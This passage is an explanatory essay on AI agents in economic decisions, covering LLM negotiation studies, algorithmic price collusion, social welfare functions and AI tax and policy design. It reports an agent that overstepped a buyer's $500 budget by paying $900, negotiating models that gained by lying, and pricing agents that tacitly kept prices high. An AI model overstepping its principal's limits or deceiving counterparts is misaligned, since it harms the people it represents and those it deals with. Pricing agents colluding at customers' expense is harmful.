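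Models also have default bargaining habits, much as Buchanan and Foster found that they have default attitudes to risk. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A buyer and a seller would therefore rank these models differently. Both would want to avoid contracts that lose money, however, and the stronger models were better at this. The weakest models in the study accepted contracts that left one side worse off in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

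An agent can also exceed the limits set by the person it represents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer's budget was $500.

### Agents against business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, set GPT-5 against students who had just taken a negotiation course at an American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the gains and the students 39.7%. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead may have come from having an easier role.

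A second exercise, about a job offer, assigned the roles at random. The students, who had received extra coaching just beforehand, got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2%. With only 40 negotiations, chance could easily explain the difference.

Job offers involve several issues, so a good negotiator can increase the deal's total value as well as take a larger share of it. Suppose a candidate values starting a month later at $3,000, and the delay costs the employer $1,000. If they agree on the later date and cut the first year's pay by $2,000, each is $1,000 better off. In a similar exercise, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible total, and pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80%, or 90% with extra software that helped them track the other side's priorities. These results are better evidence of decision quality than the split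 of a property price, because both sides can gain from a higher total.

Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get larger shares. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to choose a negotiator by its share alone, because a company that expects to deal with the same supplier again has a reputation to protect.

The supplier's attitude to machines matters too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in which any two of three players could agree on how to share 12 points. All the players were people, but some appeared to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those with the AI label earned about 18% less. The penalty was much the same when the instructions said the AI was acting for a human. A company could therefore lose money by replacing a human negotiator with an equally good AI agent, at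 least if the other side knows. Real suppliers may care less about the label than players of an online game.

### High prices without an agreement

The agents in the vending simulation emailed one another to fix prices. Pricing programs can also reach high prices without exchanging messages, which is harder for the law to address because competition authorities mostly look for explicit agreements.

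In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. If both sellers cared only about the current period, they would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. A program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each price it might charge after each pair of earlier prices. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning a profit of $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updated the entry:

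$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience, and $\delta$, set to 0.95, is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They had no instructions to cooperate and, at the start, no information about the market.

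They ended up earning profits between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. The average was 85% in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. If we multiply profits per period by 100, each seller would earn about 22 under competition, 34 under monopoly and 32 at the price implied by that average.

A seller earning 32 could undercut its rival and make about 35 for one period. But the programs had learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return gradually to the high price. Even one period of competitive pricing afterwards would cost the first seller 10, more than the 3 it gained. When Calvano and colleagues lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% of the possible gain. It was also small when the programs had no memory. So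 the programs seem to keep prices high as a strategy, not because they haven't learned that a lower price would sell more.

At a typical setting, the programs had to learn for an average of 850,000 periods before their behavior stabilized, which would take 97 years if they changed prices every hour. However, they began raising prices much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it.

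### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that chose the software might have been becoming more profitable anyway. The researchers therefore relied on decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which affect whether a station adopts the software but are less likely to reflect local conditions.

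In a 2020 working paper, Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at those without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had just been better at predicting demand, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. The pattern is more consistent with weaker competition, though it can't show what the programs had learned.

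The margin is a small part of the price. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% increase in the margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6% of the price. Drivers might not notice, but the extra cents add up to a lot of money across a whole country.

### Language models that set prices

Language models have revived the question because they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a more competitive market, where two sellers offer identical products and all the customers go to the cheaper one. In this market, most conventional learning programs eventually charged close to cost.

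Language-model agents that set a price every period and could read the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high when competing with each other. Other agents, which saw only summaries of their own profits and updated a set of price probabilities once every 25 periods, drifted towards competitive prices. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the details that determine whether customers pay too much.

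Whether higher profit means a better decision depends on where the profit comes from. If a shop's agent throws away $100 less milk, the owner gains $100 and nobody loses. But in Calvano and colleagues' market, at the 85% level, higher prices cost buyers about $1.35 for every dollar the sellers gain, because some people stop buying products that are worth more to them than they cost to make. The programs' decisions are good for the owners, provided there are no fines, but bad by any standard that counts a dollar equally whoever has it.

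### Adding up different people's utilities

Governments can't leave the customers out, so they need some way to combine people's interests. Economists call a formula for doing this a social welfare function. A common version is

$$W = \sum_i w_i\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is the weight that society gives it. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social welfare must take this form if society and each of its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and society is indifferent whenever everyone else is. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Since people's choices don't put their utilities on a common scale, somebody has to make a further value judgement.

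Suppose one policy gives two people incomes of $20,000 and $80,000, and another gives them $35,000 and $55,000. The first policy's total is $10,000 higher. If we give both people Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and the same weight, the second policy is better.

The AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce, uses machine learning to set tax rates in a simulated economy. Stephan Zheng and colleagues described it in 2020, and again in *Science Advances* in 2022. In the simulation, a few agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. One learning program controls the agents and is rewarded for their income and penalized for their work, while another sets the tax rates. Both learn together, so the tax program has to account for how the agents will respond. Some agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

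The tax program's objective was total income multiplied by a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 16% higher on this measure than a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to them. When more than a hundred people played a simplified version of the game, the program's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula.

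Multiplying income by equality involves a strong judgement, though it sounds like a neutral compromise. With four people, the product equals a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights of 2 for the poorest, 4/3 and 2/3 for the next two, and 0 for the richest, so an extra dollar for the richest person adds nothing. Some people would endorse that weighting, but the 16% improvement means little to anyone who would find it absurd.

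### Letting people vote

Another approach is to ask the people affected, as Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind did in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round of their game, four players received different numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 4 to a shared fund, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16. An equal split gives everyone 4. A split in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 6.4 and the others 3.2 each. If the split is instead proportional to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed, the rich player gets about 1.9 and the others about 4.7 each.

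Koster and colleagues trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win votes. The learned rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their money they gave, and returned very little to those who gave less than about half. New players tried this rule and a rival, then voted on which to use again. The learned rule got more votes than each of the three simple rules above. It also beat human referees who had practised dividing the money and were paid according to their popularity.

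This is one of the few direct comparisons of a machine with people on a policy question, and the machine won the vote. But voting is a kind of social welfare function, one that counts everyone equally regardless of how much each person minds losing. In a group with one rich player and three poor ones, a rule can win by taking a lot from the rich player and giving a little to each of the others. The players had also received their coins by chance, and people might vote differently on money they had worked for.

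### Private and social objectives

Companies with their own objectives make most decisions that affect the public. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) study such decisions using a social welfare function that can give more weight to outcomes for a disadvantaged group. Suppose an employer has one job and two candidates, with predicted outputs of 100 and 90. If society gives the second candidate's group a weight of 1.2, the 90 counts as 108, and the second candidate should get the job.

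The weights change who gets hired, but not the predictions. Rambachan and colleagues prove that a planner who makes the decisions directly would want the most accurate predictions possible, however much the planner cares about equality. The planner would act on that concern by setting different cutoffs for the groups. The lenders' estimates of repayment are separate from their attitudes to risk in the same way.

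A private employer may not share society's goals, and may even want to discriminate. When people do the hiring, a regulator can't easily tell whether they rejected someone because of a useful prediction or because of prejudice. If an employer uses an algorithm and has to disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can check. In Rambachan and colleagues' model, full disclosure removes discrimination entirely. Real disclosure would probably achieve less, since that result depends on assumptions, including that everyone agrees on what makes a good employee.

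Agreement on the objective is often missing. Rambachan and colleagues mention a health-care algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost instead of how ill they were, which led to large racial disparities. The provider did care about costs, so the algorithm may have served it quite well, but the patients would have chosen a different objective.

### Central banks and traders who learn the rules

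Central banks try to serve the public by influencing what people expect. When a bank raises its interest rate, the effect on mortgages and investment depends largely on what traders think it will do next. Setting rates also involves a value judgement, because two banks with identical forecasts can reasonably disagree about how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation.

AI can help with the forecasts, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) thinks its benefits to finance will probably outweigh the risks. But he also describes a speculative scenario of what he calls asymmetric understanding, where trading agents understand the central bank much better than it understands them. The agents can study all its speeches and past decisions, while nobody can explain in human terms why the agents trade as they do.

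If agents know when a central bank will step in, they could take risks that force it to rescue them. Suppose a fund can make a bet with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 14. The bet loses 2 on average, so a risk-neutral fund should refuse it. If the fund knows that the central bank will limit its loss to 4, the bet gains 3 on average, and the public bears the other 10 when the bet loses. An agent that takes the bet makes a good decision for the fund by exploiting a weakness in the bank's rule.

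Brunnermeier suggests that central banks facing such agents should prefer simple, strict rules to finely tuned ones, which give a clever opponent more to exploit. Vagueness would no longer help much, because the agents could work out the hidden rule from the bank's behaviour. Genuine randomness would still work. If the bank rescued the fund with probability $q$, the bet would be worth $5q-2$ on average, and a risk-neutral fund would refuse it whenever $q$ was below 0.4. But the bank would have to stick to the result of the draw during a crisis, when a rescue might well be better for everyone.
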